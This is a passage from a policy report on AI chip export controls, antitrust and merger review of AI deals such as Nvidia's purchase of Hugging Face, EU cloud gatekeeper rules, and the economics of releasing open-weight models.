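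CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* identifies two mistakes in this design. BIS underestimated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips, and it relied too heavily on connection speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable. Chinese companies also found ways around the rules. The speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

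In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and began requiring licences for exports to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. A later update added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign buyers that need special permission, and rewarded allies such as Japan and the Netherlands for adopting similar controls (CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*).

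In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It extended licensing worldwide and added a control on the parameters of some closed models. The United States and 18 favoured partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, kept fairly easy access, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes were shut out. BIS would have limited how much advanced computing power most other countries, including Poland, India and Brazil, could have.

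Nvidia, Oracle and governments outside the favoured group publicly opposed the framework. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), officials promised a replacement but didn't fully specify it. For the next 18 months, exporters were unsure which parts of the old guidance still applied.

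### Bargaining with the Gulf states

The Trump administration chose to negotiate with individual countries instead. That same month, the president visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, including a gigawatt for OpenAI and its partners. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

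Reuters reported that the preliminary terms allowed the Emirates up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. The licences that followed covered far fewer chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each.

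These agreements give the Gulf states equipment in their own territory, which they may value for its own sake. American companies still get most of the capacity under the reported Emirati terms. The US government also keeps its leverage, because the November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which has long included Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. A later administration could therefore slow deliveries without cancelling the agreements.

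### Selling to China, then stopping

Policy on China changed direction several times. In April 2025, the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits. It reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. After a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200 (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

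In January 2026, BIS issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China and Macau. The conditions in the Federal Register openly made export policy a way to allocate chips. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, so if American customers bought a million H200s, China and Macau could receive at most 500,000. Exporters also had to show that Chinese orders would not take foundry capacity away from American ones. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and the US government collected a 25 percent tariff on them.

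Nvidia and AMD applied to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

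In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of those chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the Chinese government was also restricting H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's Reuters report. Nvidia's reported sales don't account for most of them. Its licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October were $2.4 billion, which would buy about 70,000 chips at the H100's original price of $34,000.

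Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and has since returned. Trump called him twice while he was away, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

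### The rules in December 2026

Chinese companies could still rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 to give the Commerce Department power over such rentals, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The administration acted without waiting for the bill to become law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, regulates the chips in the data centre rather than the customer's connection.

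A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies from China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, far fewer than the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1. Chips at several sites count together if the operator links the sites into one system. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

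The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a higher-than-normal risk that the chips would be diverted. American companies operating there are exempt if exporters file reports. The same document formally repealed the diffusion framework.

BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). This unusual arrangement shows how far influence had moved from the department with formal authority. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticised Lutnick's department for being slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Bessent now says no further limits on older chips are needed. The Senate Banking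 Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments, which the law allows for export controls. Nvidia could lobby the president directly, but a Malaysian cloud company learned of its new obligations only when the rule became public.

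### Have the controls worked?

The controls have probably reduced the compute available in China, though by less than the official figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a total of roughly 2 million, less than half of what Google alone owned.

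The research firm SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At Colossus 1's power use per chip, that would be about 1.1 million chips, which is within Epoch AI's range but well above its median. The two estimates cover different periods and may count chips of different speeds, and smugglers try not to leave records.

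A change in licensing policy can add as much to China's compute as years of smuggling. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all 880,000 chips covered by the H200 approvals, China's compute would have increased by more than 40 percent, since an H200 calculates at about the same speed as an H100.

China's own chip industry has grown but remains small. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, beyond the 14-nanometre limit the controls were meant to enforce. Huawei's Ascend chips made up about 6 percent of the AI chips sold worldwide in 2025. Huawei can't use TSMC, so it depends on a separate supply chain without EUV machines. Allied controls also restrict its access to foreign HBM.

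The controls' effect on Chinese models is much harder to judge. DeepSeek's rapid rise on Vercel's gateway is one sign that the controls haven't kept Chinese developers out of the competition, but those developers might have done better with more chips. They have also had smuggled chips, rented chips and chips bought before the controls, and some have trained on the outputs of American models, so nobody can observe how well they would have done with only the chips Washington meant them to have.

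SemiAnalysis expects the November rule to push Chinese laboratories to train models at home and run them overseas. If so, the laboratories might still serve foreign customers, but they would depend more on domestic chips for training, which determines how capable their models are.

### Security, substitutes and American incumbents

BIS argues that the controls are needed because large amounts of compute can train and run models for cyber-espionage, weapons design and other military work. The controls can limit China's compute without stopping all smuggling. If smuggling is slow, expensive and unreliable, a Chinese laboratory will have fewer chips than it would in an open market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and help it develop better frontier models. It also acknowledges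 that restrictions harm American competitiveness and innovation.

Shortages strengthen the security case. When memory or packaging limits production, a chip sold to Alibaba may be one that an American or European developer can't get. Nvidia also loses little by giving up a Chinese order if another customer is waiting for the same chip. Both points would weaken if supply caught up with demand.

Huang argues that the United States is better off when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. In April 2026, he told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). Nvidia gains from this view, but the mechanism behind it is real. If Chinese programmers can't get Nvidia chips, they write their software for Huawei's. Huawei then earns money to improve its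 next chip, and other customers find it easier to switch to Huawei.

The evidence for this is mixed. SMIC had made a simple 7-nanometre chip before October 2022, so the controls didn't start China's effort. The Chinese government also held back H200 imports when Washington was willing to allow them, which suggests that lifting the controls wouldn't win back the whole market. But Chinese buyers had by then seen American policy reverse more than once, and a company that may lose its supplier has good reason to pay for a local alternative. Limits on finished chips therefore create customers for Huawei, but how fast its chips improve depends heavily on the controls on lithography machines and memory, which make it harder for Huawei to serve those customers.

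The rules themselves provide firmer support for the claim that controls entrench American providers. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence to buy advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia, while Microsoft or Google can receive the same chips for a nearby site under the exemption. Both must check who owns their customers, but a hyperscaler can spread the cost of those checks over far more business. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

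One reason for the exemption is that Washington can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. It could still offer a licence on equal terms to any foreign cloud provider that accepted inspections and reported its customers. Companies that want this change have until 19 January 2027 to send comments to BIS.

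## What can competition authorities stop?

A competition authority can block a merger, approve it with conditions, or order a powerful company to stop shutting out its rivals. It can't normally object when a company grows by its own efforts. Google needed no merger approval to design AI chips, build a cloud and train Gemini, but a chip company usually needs approval to buy a large software company. Authorities therefore have the most influence when companies grow through deals, as Nvidia hopes to do by buying Hugging Face.

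### How a merger review works

Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open-weight models. According to NVIDIA, the site has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. That is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026).

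Companies must report a merger in advance if it passes a notification threshold. Officials then look for a theory of harm, which explains how the deal would weaken competition. They test it against company documents and the views of customers and rivals. If the evidence supports the theory, the companies can offer remedies, such as selling a division or promising to keep supplying competitors. If remedies can't settle the dispute, it usually ends up in court.

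| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Deals that companies must report | Mainly those above a certain value | Mainly those between companies with high turnover |
| Length of the first review | Usually 30 days | Usually 25 working days |
| Legal test | Whether the deal may substantially lessen competition | Whether it would significantly impede effective competition |
| Who can block the deal | A federal court, if the Justice Department or the FTC sues | The European Commission, subject to appeal in the EU's courts |

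A price of $12.93 billion is far above the American threshold. The EU threshold is a problem for the Commission because, as *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) explains, at least two of the companies must normally each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. Even if Hugging Face earned all of its $150 million revenue (about €129 million) in the EU, it would reach only about half the required amount.

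Turnover is a poor measure of the importance of a company that gives most of its service away. Hugging Face matters to competition because millions of developers look for models there, even though most of them pay nothing.

The American review is at an early stage. Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals. If officials need more than the first 30 days, they can issue a "second request", which demands much more information and delays the deal. They had not announced one by 29 October, according to 方 (2026) in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

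### What Nvidia could gain by favouring its own chips

Nvidia and Hugging Face mostly sell different things, so the merger wouldn't remove a direct competitor. The concern is foreclosure, in which the merged company makes it harder for rivals to compete. If Hugging Face's software supported each new Nvidia chip immediately but each new AMD chip six months later, many developers who run models from the site would choose Nvidia. Nvidia might also learn from the site's traffic which models were gaining users, and on whose chips, before its rivals did.

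Nvidia would have a strong incentive to favour its own chips because its chip business is so much larger than Hugging Face's business. If doing so drove away half of Hugging Face's customers, the lost revenue would be about $75 million a year. At the H100's original price of $34,000, Nvidia could make that up by selling about 2,200 more chips, a tiny fraction of the millions it has sold.

This incentive has a limit. Hugging Face is valuable because nearly everyone uses it. If Nvidia made the site much worse for its rivals' customers, they could leave and take their models with them, since anyone may copy most of the models to another site. Small disadvantages are more plausible than open exclusion and harder for an authority to detect.

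Ten civil-society organisations have asked European competition authorities to investigate the deal. They argue that open models could free Europe from depending on American model developers, but that Nvidia could replace this with dependence on its chips. An opinion article in Brussels Report agrees that Hugging Face must stay neutral, but accepts Nvidia's assurance that it will and concludes that the deal serves Europe's interests.

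### Is a promise of neutrality enough?

Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips, clouds and models, and that developers won't have to use Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue says it will remain an independent, neutral platform inside Nvidia, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026).

The promise rules out the most blatant foreclosure but leaves room for subtler forms. Delaying support for an AMD chip by six months wouldn't clearly break it, nor would listing models tuned for Nvidia's chips first in search results. A binding remedy could require Hugging Face to support rival chips as quickly as Nvidia's, keep rivals' data away from Nvidia's sales staff, and let an independent monitor check both.

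MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that neutrality will become the central issue in the reviews. When Nvidia tried to buy Arm, a British company that licenses chip designs to much of the industry, it similarly said it would keep Arm neutral. The European Commission considered Nvidia's early concessions insufficient and opened an investigation, according to TelecomLead's *Nvidia faces EU probe for the $54 bn bid for ARM*. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in 2022.

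Arm's customers had more to lose, because a company that has built its chips around Arm's designs may need years to replace them. Blocking a merger can also settle little. Arm stayed independent but expanded into its customers' business anyway, and according to Bologa, the FTC is now reportedly investigating whether Arm is using control of its designs to help its own data-centre chips.

In the case of Hugging Face, American authorities will probably prefer a settlement to a lawsuit. *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), by Goodwin, a law firm that advises technology companies, finds that large technology deals have recently faced few in-depth reviews and no attempts to block them. The authorities have also become more willing to accept promises about future behaviour. Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, left in February 2026 amid reports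 of friction with the rest of the administration. Goodwin advises companies that people outside the competition authorities may now influence the outcome of prominent cases.

### Run:ai and the limits of European power

The European Commission can sometimes review a deal below its thresholds if a member state refers it under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. In September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina that the Commission can't accept a referral from a country that has no power to review the deal under its own law.

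Some countries get around this limit by giving their authorities "call-in" powers over small deals that may harm competition. Nvidia's deal to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out work among AI chips, fell below both the Italian and the EU thresholds. Italy called it in and referred it to the Commission. According to Weil's *Catch me if you can*, this was the first referral the Commission accepted after the Illumina ruling.

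A coalition of civil-society groups told the European Commission that Run:ai's software would add another barrier around Nvidia's chip business (Article 19's *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024)). The Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai without conditions. The Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition of Run:ai* called on authorities to investigate more deeply and to break up or prohibit such deals.

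Nvidia got its approval but is still challenging the Commission's right to review the deal. It argues that Italy's call-in power is so loosely defined that companies can't know in advance which deals it covers, and that Italy sent the referral too late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-15/25*, 2025). At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia hadn't challenged Italy's decision in the Italian courts (Boyce, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*, 2026).

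The EU's General Court is due to rule in Nvidia's case on 16 December 2026. Nvidia will keep Run:ai either way, but the ruling could determine how Europe reviews takeovers of companies with little turnover, such as Hugging Face. If Nvidia loses, countries with call-in powers can continue to refer such deals to the Commission. If it wins, the Commission will need a referral from a country whose ordinary rules cover the deal.

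A victory could also make merger review harder for companies. Nine EU countries have call-in powers and another 12 are due to get them, Geoffrey Gray said at a conference, according to MLex. If these countries can't refer deals to the Commission, several of them may review the same deal at different times and reach different decisions.

### Hiring the team instead of buying the company

In its largest deal, Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to pay $20 billion to license Groq's chip designs and hire its leaders, rather than buy the company. Groq designs chips for running trained models, so it competed with Nvidia as well as supplying inference. The price was 50% more than Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face, yet Nvidia didn't have to notify anyone of the deal.

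American notification rules cover purchases of voting shares, assets and stakes in unincorporated businesses. As Goodwin explains, a company that hires a start-up's staff and takes a non-exclusive licence to its technology often acquires none of these. The start-up still exists and may license the same technology to others, but it may have lost the people who could improve that technology and can stop being an effective competitor.

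The Justice Department is now examining whether Nvidia arranged the Groq deal this way to avoid a review, according to Stan. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked Nvidia the same question in March (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal…*, 2026). In an earlier letter to the authorities, they and Senator Ron Wyden also pointed to Meta's $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI and Google's $2.4 billion deal with the coding start-up Windsurf.

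No American authority had acted against one of these hiring and licensing deals by July 2026. Goodwin reads this as a sign that existing law may be hard to use unless officials can show that a company deliberately evaded it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, says the authority is looking closely at the deals, but he argues that companies turned to them partly because the previous administration was hostile to ordinary acquisitions.

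The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further by treating a hiring and licensing deal as a merger under British law. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection, the maker of a chatbot called Pi, and licensed its technology. The CMA decided that a team, together with its know-how and the right to use its technology, could count as part of a business. It still cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection had few users and was not a strong competitor.

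That decision means a company can't escape British review just by hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up. It also shows that even when the authority can review a deal, it must still prove that the start-up would have mattered as a competitor. This is hardest to prove early on, when a start-up may have excellent researchers and almost no customers.

### When does a partnership become a merger?

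The CMA can treat a minority investment as a merger if the investor gains "material influence" over the company's policy, which is a lower standard than control. Besides the Inflection deal, the CMA examined four partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation.

| Partnership | CMA decision | Why it fell outside merger control |
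|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Microsoft's small investment gave it no material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' market shares were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence but had not gained control |

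The OpenAI case took longest, at 15 months. The CMA began gathering views in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. It found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and asked whether that influence had grown into control over OpenAI's commercial policy, which would count as a new merger. It concluded that Microsoft did not have that control, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on it for compute. The CMA stressed that this was a decision about its own powers and didn't mean the partnership was harmless.

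These cases expose a gap in merger control, because an investor can gain a good deal of influence over a competitor without controlling it. The European Commission's draft merger guidelines, published in April 2026, would narrow the gap a little by naming minority shareholdings as a possible source of harm, but they can't give the Commission power over a stake that doesn't count as a merger.

Minority stakes can also lead to full purchases. Nvidia already holds shares in Reflection AI and, according to Stan, has been in talks to take it over or invest more. An authority reviewing that deal in isolation might see little harm in it, but combined with Hugging Face, the deal would give Nvidia both a developer of open models and the main place where people find them.

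### Does Nvidia tie its chips to other products?

Merger law does not cover market power that a company already holds. To act against that power, an authority must show that the company has broken the rules on conduct, which prohibit the abuse of a dominant position in Europe and monopolisation in the United States.

The Justice Department began investigating Nvidia's conduct under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. Officials are looking at its acquisitions, investments and treatment of customers. One question is whether Nvidia engaged in tying by offering customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to a Reuters report relayed in 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*.

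Tying works especially well during a shortage. Suppose a cloud company wants 10,000 chips, each of which would earn it $10,000 a year. Nvidia offers 7,000, or all 10,000 if the company also buys Nvidia's networking equipment. A rival sells equally good equipment for $20 million less. If the cloud company chose the rival, it would save $20 million but lose $30 million of income in the first year from the 3,000 chips it didn't get, so it buys the equipment from Nvidia. Nvidia wins the sale without changing the list price of its chips.

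The same pattern could have an innocent explanation. Nvidia designs its chips and networking equipment to work together, and a customer that buys both may be ready to use them sooner. Officials therefore need evidence that Nvidia made one purchase a condition of the other. The best witnesses are Nvidia's customers, who may not want to testify against a company that decides how many chips they will get next year.

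The Justice Department has not accused Nvidia of breaking the law. France's competition authority has been investigating the company for longer and said in July 2026 that it had almost finished (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is meant to avoid such long investigations. The European Commission designates very large platforms as "gatekeepers" when businesses depend on them to reach their customers, and each gatekeeper must follow a fixed list of rules. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a particular practice harmed competition.

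On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud services covered by the Digital Markets Act (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that they must make it easier for customers to move their data and to switch between software services offered through the clouds, and that they can be fined up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

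Neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's cloud met the DMA's usual numerical thresholds, which rely on measures such as the number of users. The Commission used its power to designate them anyway after a year-long investigation. In June, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services…* (2026) found that customers were locked in and that switching was expensive. It also found that a cloud company's AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor for customers choosing a cloud.

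The designation could affect AI by making it cheaper to switch clouds. A bank that keeps its records on Azure may choose an AI model that Azure offers because moving the records elsewhere is slow and costly. If moving them becomes cheap, a developer that sells through a different cloud has a better chance of winning the bank's business. The new rules do less for a developer that needs compute, because they don't require Amazon or Microsoft to allocate scarce chips fairly.

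The Commission isn't sure how well the DMA suits cloud computing. The law's drafters mainly had consumer platforms such as app stores in mind, and the Commission is still investigating separately whether the rules work for clouds. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Amazon plans to challenge its gatekeeper designation in court, and that Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google Cloud.

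Britain chose a gentler approach to the same two companies. In March 2026 the CMA accepted non-binding commitments from Amazon and Microsoft to reduce or remove the fees they charge customers for taking data out, and to make their clouds work better with others. It also announced an investigation into whether Microsoft makes its business software more expensive to run on rival clouds. Voluntary commitments can take effect sooner than a rule that a company fights in court, but the CMA can't fine the companies for breaking them.

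### Access to search and to WhatsApp

A developer also needs a way to reach consumers, and Google controls several. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. In September 2025 he barred Google from making such agreements exclusive and ordered it to share some search data with qualified rivals, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

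The remedies ban exclusive agreements for the Gemini app as well, so Google can't pay a phone maker to shut out ChatGPT. Google can still pay to place Gemini prominently, and smaller developers could find it hard to match the price. An AI developer that qualifies for the search data could use it to improve its assistant's answers about current events.

Google has appealed the finding that it broke the law, and the government has appealed the judge's refusal to order a sale of Chrome. In July 2026, Goodwin expected the court of appeals to hear arguments late that year at the earliest.

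The European Commission is using the DMA to pursue similar aims. In April 2026 it proposed that Google give rival assistants the same access to Android features that Gemini has, and share anonymised search data with competitors, including chatbot developers. It set a 27 July deadline for final decisions.

The Commission acted much faster over WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp. The ban took effect in January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only assistant on the service. In March, Meta let the others return for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee as bad as the ban.

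On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days (European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026)). This was an interim measure, a temporary order the Commission can issue before it has proved its case. To issue one, it must show that the company appears to have broken the law and that waiting could cause serious and irreparable harm. The Commission had used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chip company Broadcom in 2019.

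Meta called the order an overreach and said it would appeal. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Up to three years is a long time for an order based on a first impression of the evidence. But if the Commission is wrong, Meta will mainly have lost some fees and some users of its own assistant, whereas without the order, a rival shut out for three years might have gone out of business.

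### Could personal agents be the next gatekeepers?

Control over such entry points may matter more as assistants become agents that shop, book travel and answer messages for their users. Colville (2026) argues in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that people could end up doing most things online through a single agent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents since mid-2026.

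An agent's developer could make more money from shops than from users. If a household spends $20,000 a year through its agent, a 5 percent commission earns the developer $1,000, about four times as much as a $20 monthly subscription. The developer would have a reason to recommend the shop that pays the highest commission, and the user might never see the alternatives. Colville also warns that an agent could use what it knows about a person to work out the highest price they would pay.

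Google, Microsoft and Meta start with an advantage because an agent is more useful when it can read a person's email, calendar and documents. Colville counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that the companies could connect to their assistants or use to promote those assistants. An independent developer needs its competitors' permission to connect to many of the same products.

Authorities have paid most attention to chips, data and clouds, but *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) similarly finds that markets are more likely to tip toward one company, and customers to become locked in, at the end of the supply chain closest to consumers. It recommends rules set in advance, like those in the DMA.

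The argument is still mostly a forecast. Six large developers are competing for users of a product that is only a few months old, and Colville accepts that abuse is less likely while people can easily change agents. Agents could also weaken existing gatekeepers, since a good one can compare prices across many shops without relying on the order of Amazon's search results. This would require Amazon to give the agent access, just as an independent assistant on WhatsApp needs access from Meta. The Commission has not designated any AI assistant under the DMA, but in its April 2026 review it left open adding generative AI to the law's list of services.

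### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Supporters of early action point to the internet, where governments mostly waited and a few companies came to dominate search, social media and online shopping. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, defended the WhatsApp order by arguing that competition "can be lost long before a final decision is adopted" when a market changes quickly.

The Google case illustrates the delay. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The judge imposed remedies almost five years after the lawsuit, and the appeals could last into 2027. By then, many people may have stopped using the kind of search in which the court is trying to restore competition.

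People who favor waiting to intervene can cite the same history. ChatGPT challenged Google before any remedy took effect. In November 2025 another judge rejected the FTC's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, finding that Meta had no monopoly when TikTok and YouTube were counted as competitors. Rivals had changed the market during the litigation. An authority that identified a dominant AI developer in 2023 would have overestimated OpenAI's hold on the market.

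TikTok shows that a new rival can appear despite Meta's acquisitions, but it doesn't show how Instagram would have competed as an independent company. Rivalry among model developers is weak evidence about competition in chips and cloud computing.

Intervention may also discourage investment. Venture funds usually make their money when a start-up goes public or is sold to a larger company, and most start-ups never go public. If authorities often block sales to the largest buyers, founders will get lower offers and investors will invest less. Hugging Face had raised $395 million before Nvidia agreed to buy it for more than 30 times that, a return that may encourage others to fund the next open platform.

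There is little sign of this effect in total funding so far. OpenAI and Anthropic raised record amounts while authorities on both sides of the Atlantic were investigating their partnerships and suppliers. The effect could still be real for smaller start-ups. The Commission's draft guidelines include an "innovation shield" meant to protect them, under which purchases of start-ups normally raise no concern. The shield doesn't cover buyers that are the largest company in the relevant market or gatekeepers under the DMA, but smaller companies can still use it.

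A simple calculation shows why the right moment to act differs from case to case. Let *p* be the probability that a deal or practice would harm competition, H the harm that early action would prevent, and C the cost of acting by mistake. Acting early is worthwhile on average if

*p* × H > (1 − *p*) × C, or equivalently *p* > C/(C + H)

Suppose H, the harm from wrongly failing to act, is 9 in two cases. Keeping WhatsApp open by mistake does 1 unit of harm, so the Commission should act if it sees more than a 10 percent chance of harm from not acting. Blocking a useful merger does 6, so an authority should block one only if that chance is above 40 percent. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning can lead someone to favour quick orders to keep access open and still be cautious about prohibiting deals.

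For Hugging Face, this reasoning favours binding conditions over a prohibition or a non-binding promise. If Nvidia already intends to remain neutral, a requirement to treat rival chips equally would barely constrain it. Authorities are best placed to obtain such conditions before the purchase is complete, while Nvidia still needs their consent. A court could order Nvidia to sell Hugging Face years later, but by then developers might have built their software around Nvidia's chips, and the sale wouldn't change that.

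## Who decides whether a model can be downloaded?

The developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, or trained parameters. Once it publishes them, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Governments that want to limit who gets the weights therefore have to act before publication or control something else that users need, as Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

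### What a download provides

A company with the weights can run the model on its own machines, train it further on its own data and, if the licence allows, sell access to it. It still has to obtain the chips, and it doesn't get the original training data or any right to the developer's next model.

Chips are a serious obstacle for the largest models. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it needs 1.1 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a company needs at least 14 just to load the model. At the $3,850 a month that Anthropic was paying SpaceX for each chip, 14 would cost about $54,000 a month. If a hosting company charged $2 per million tokens, the same money would buy 27 billion tokens, enough to summarise about 1.3 million of the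 lawyer's leases.

Most customers will therefore rent an open-weight model from a host. They still benefit from the release because they can switch to another host that offers the same model.

### Why give a model away?

A developer that gives up licence revenue usually hopes to earn money from something else. Suppose a cloud company could make $50 million by selling exclusive access to its model. If publishing the weights brings in $300 million of extra cloud business at a 25 percent margin, the company earns $75 million instead. A developer that doesn't sell cloud services can't earn money this way, which helps explain why Anthropic keeps its weights private.

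Amazon (2026) says its customers wanted to run Ergo on their own hardware and customise it. They had also asked for an open-weight model from an American provider (Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). But Amazon designed Ergo alongside one of its own inference chips. A "Turbo" version on those chips produces 2,200 tokens per second, compared with just over 400 for the standard version on Amazon's cloud, reports Millward (2026) in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. Anyone can download Ergo, but customers have to use Amazon's service to get the Turbo speed.

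Nvidia has a similar interest, since everyone who runs an open-weight model needs chips. Nvidia and 24 other technology companies published a letter in favour of open weights in July 2026 (Prior (2026), in *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*).

A free model may also hurt the leading developer by forcing it to charge less. A developer behind the frontier gives up less by publishing its weights, because it can't charge frontier prices anyway. Publishing also helps Chinese developers, who have too few chips to serve the whole world, because American and European hosts can run their models for them.

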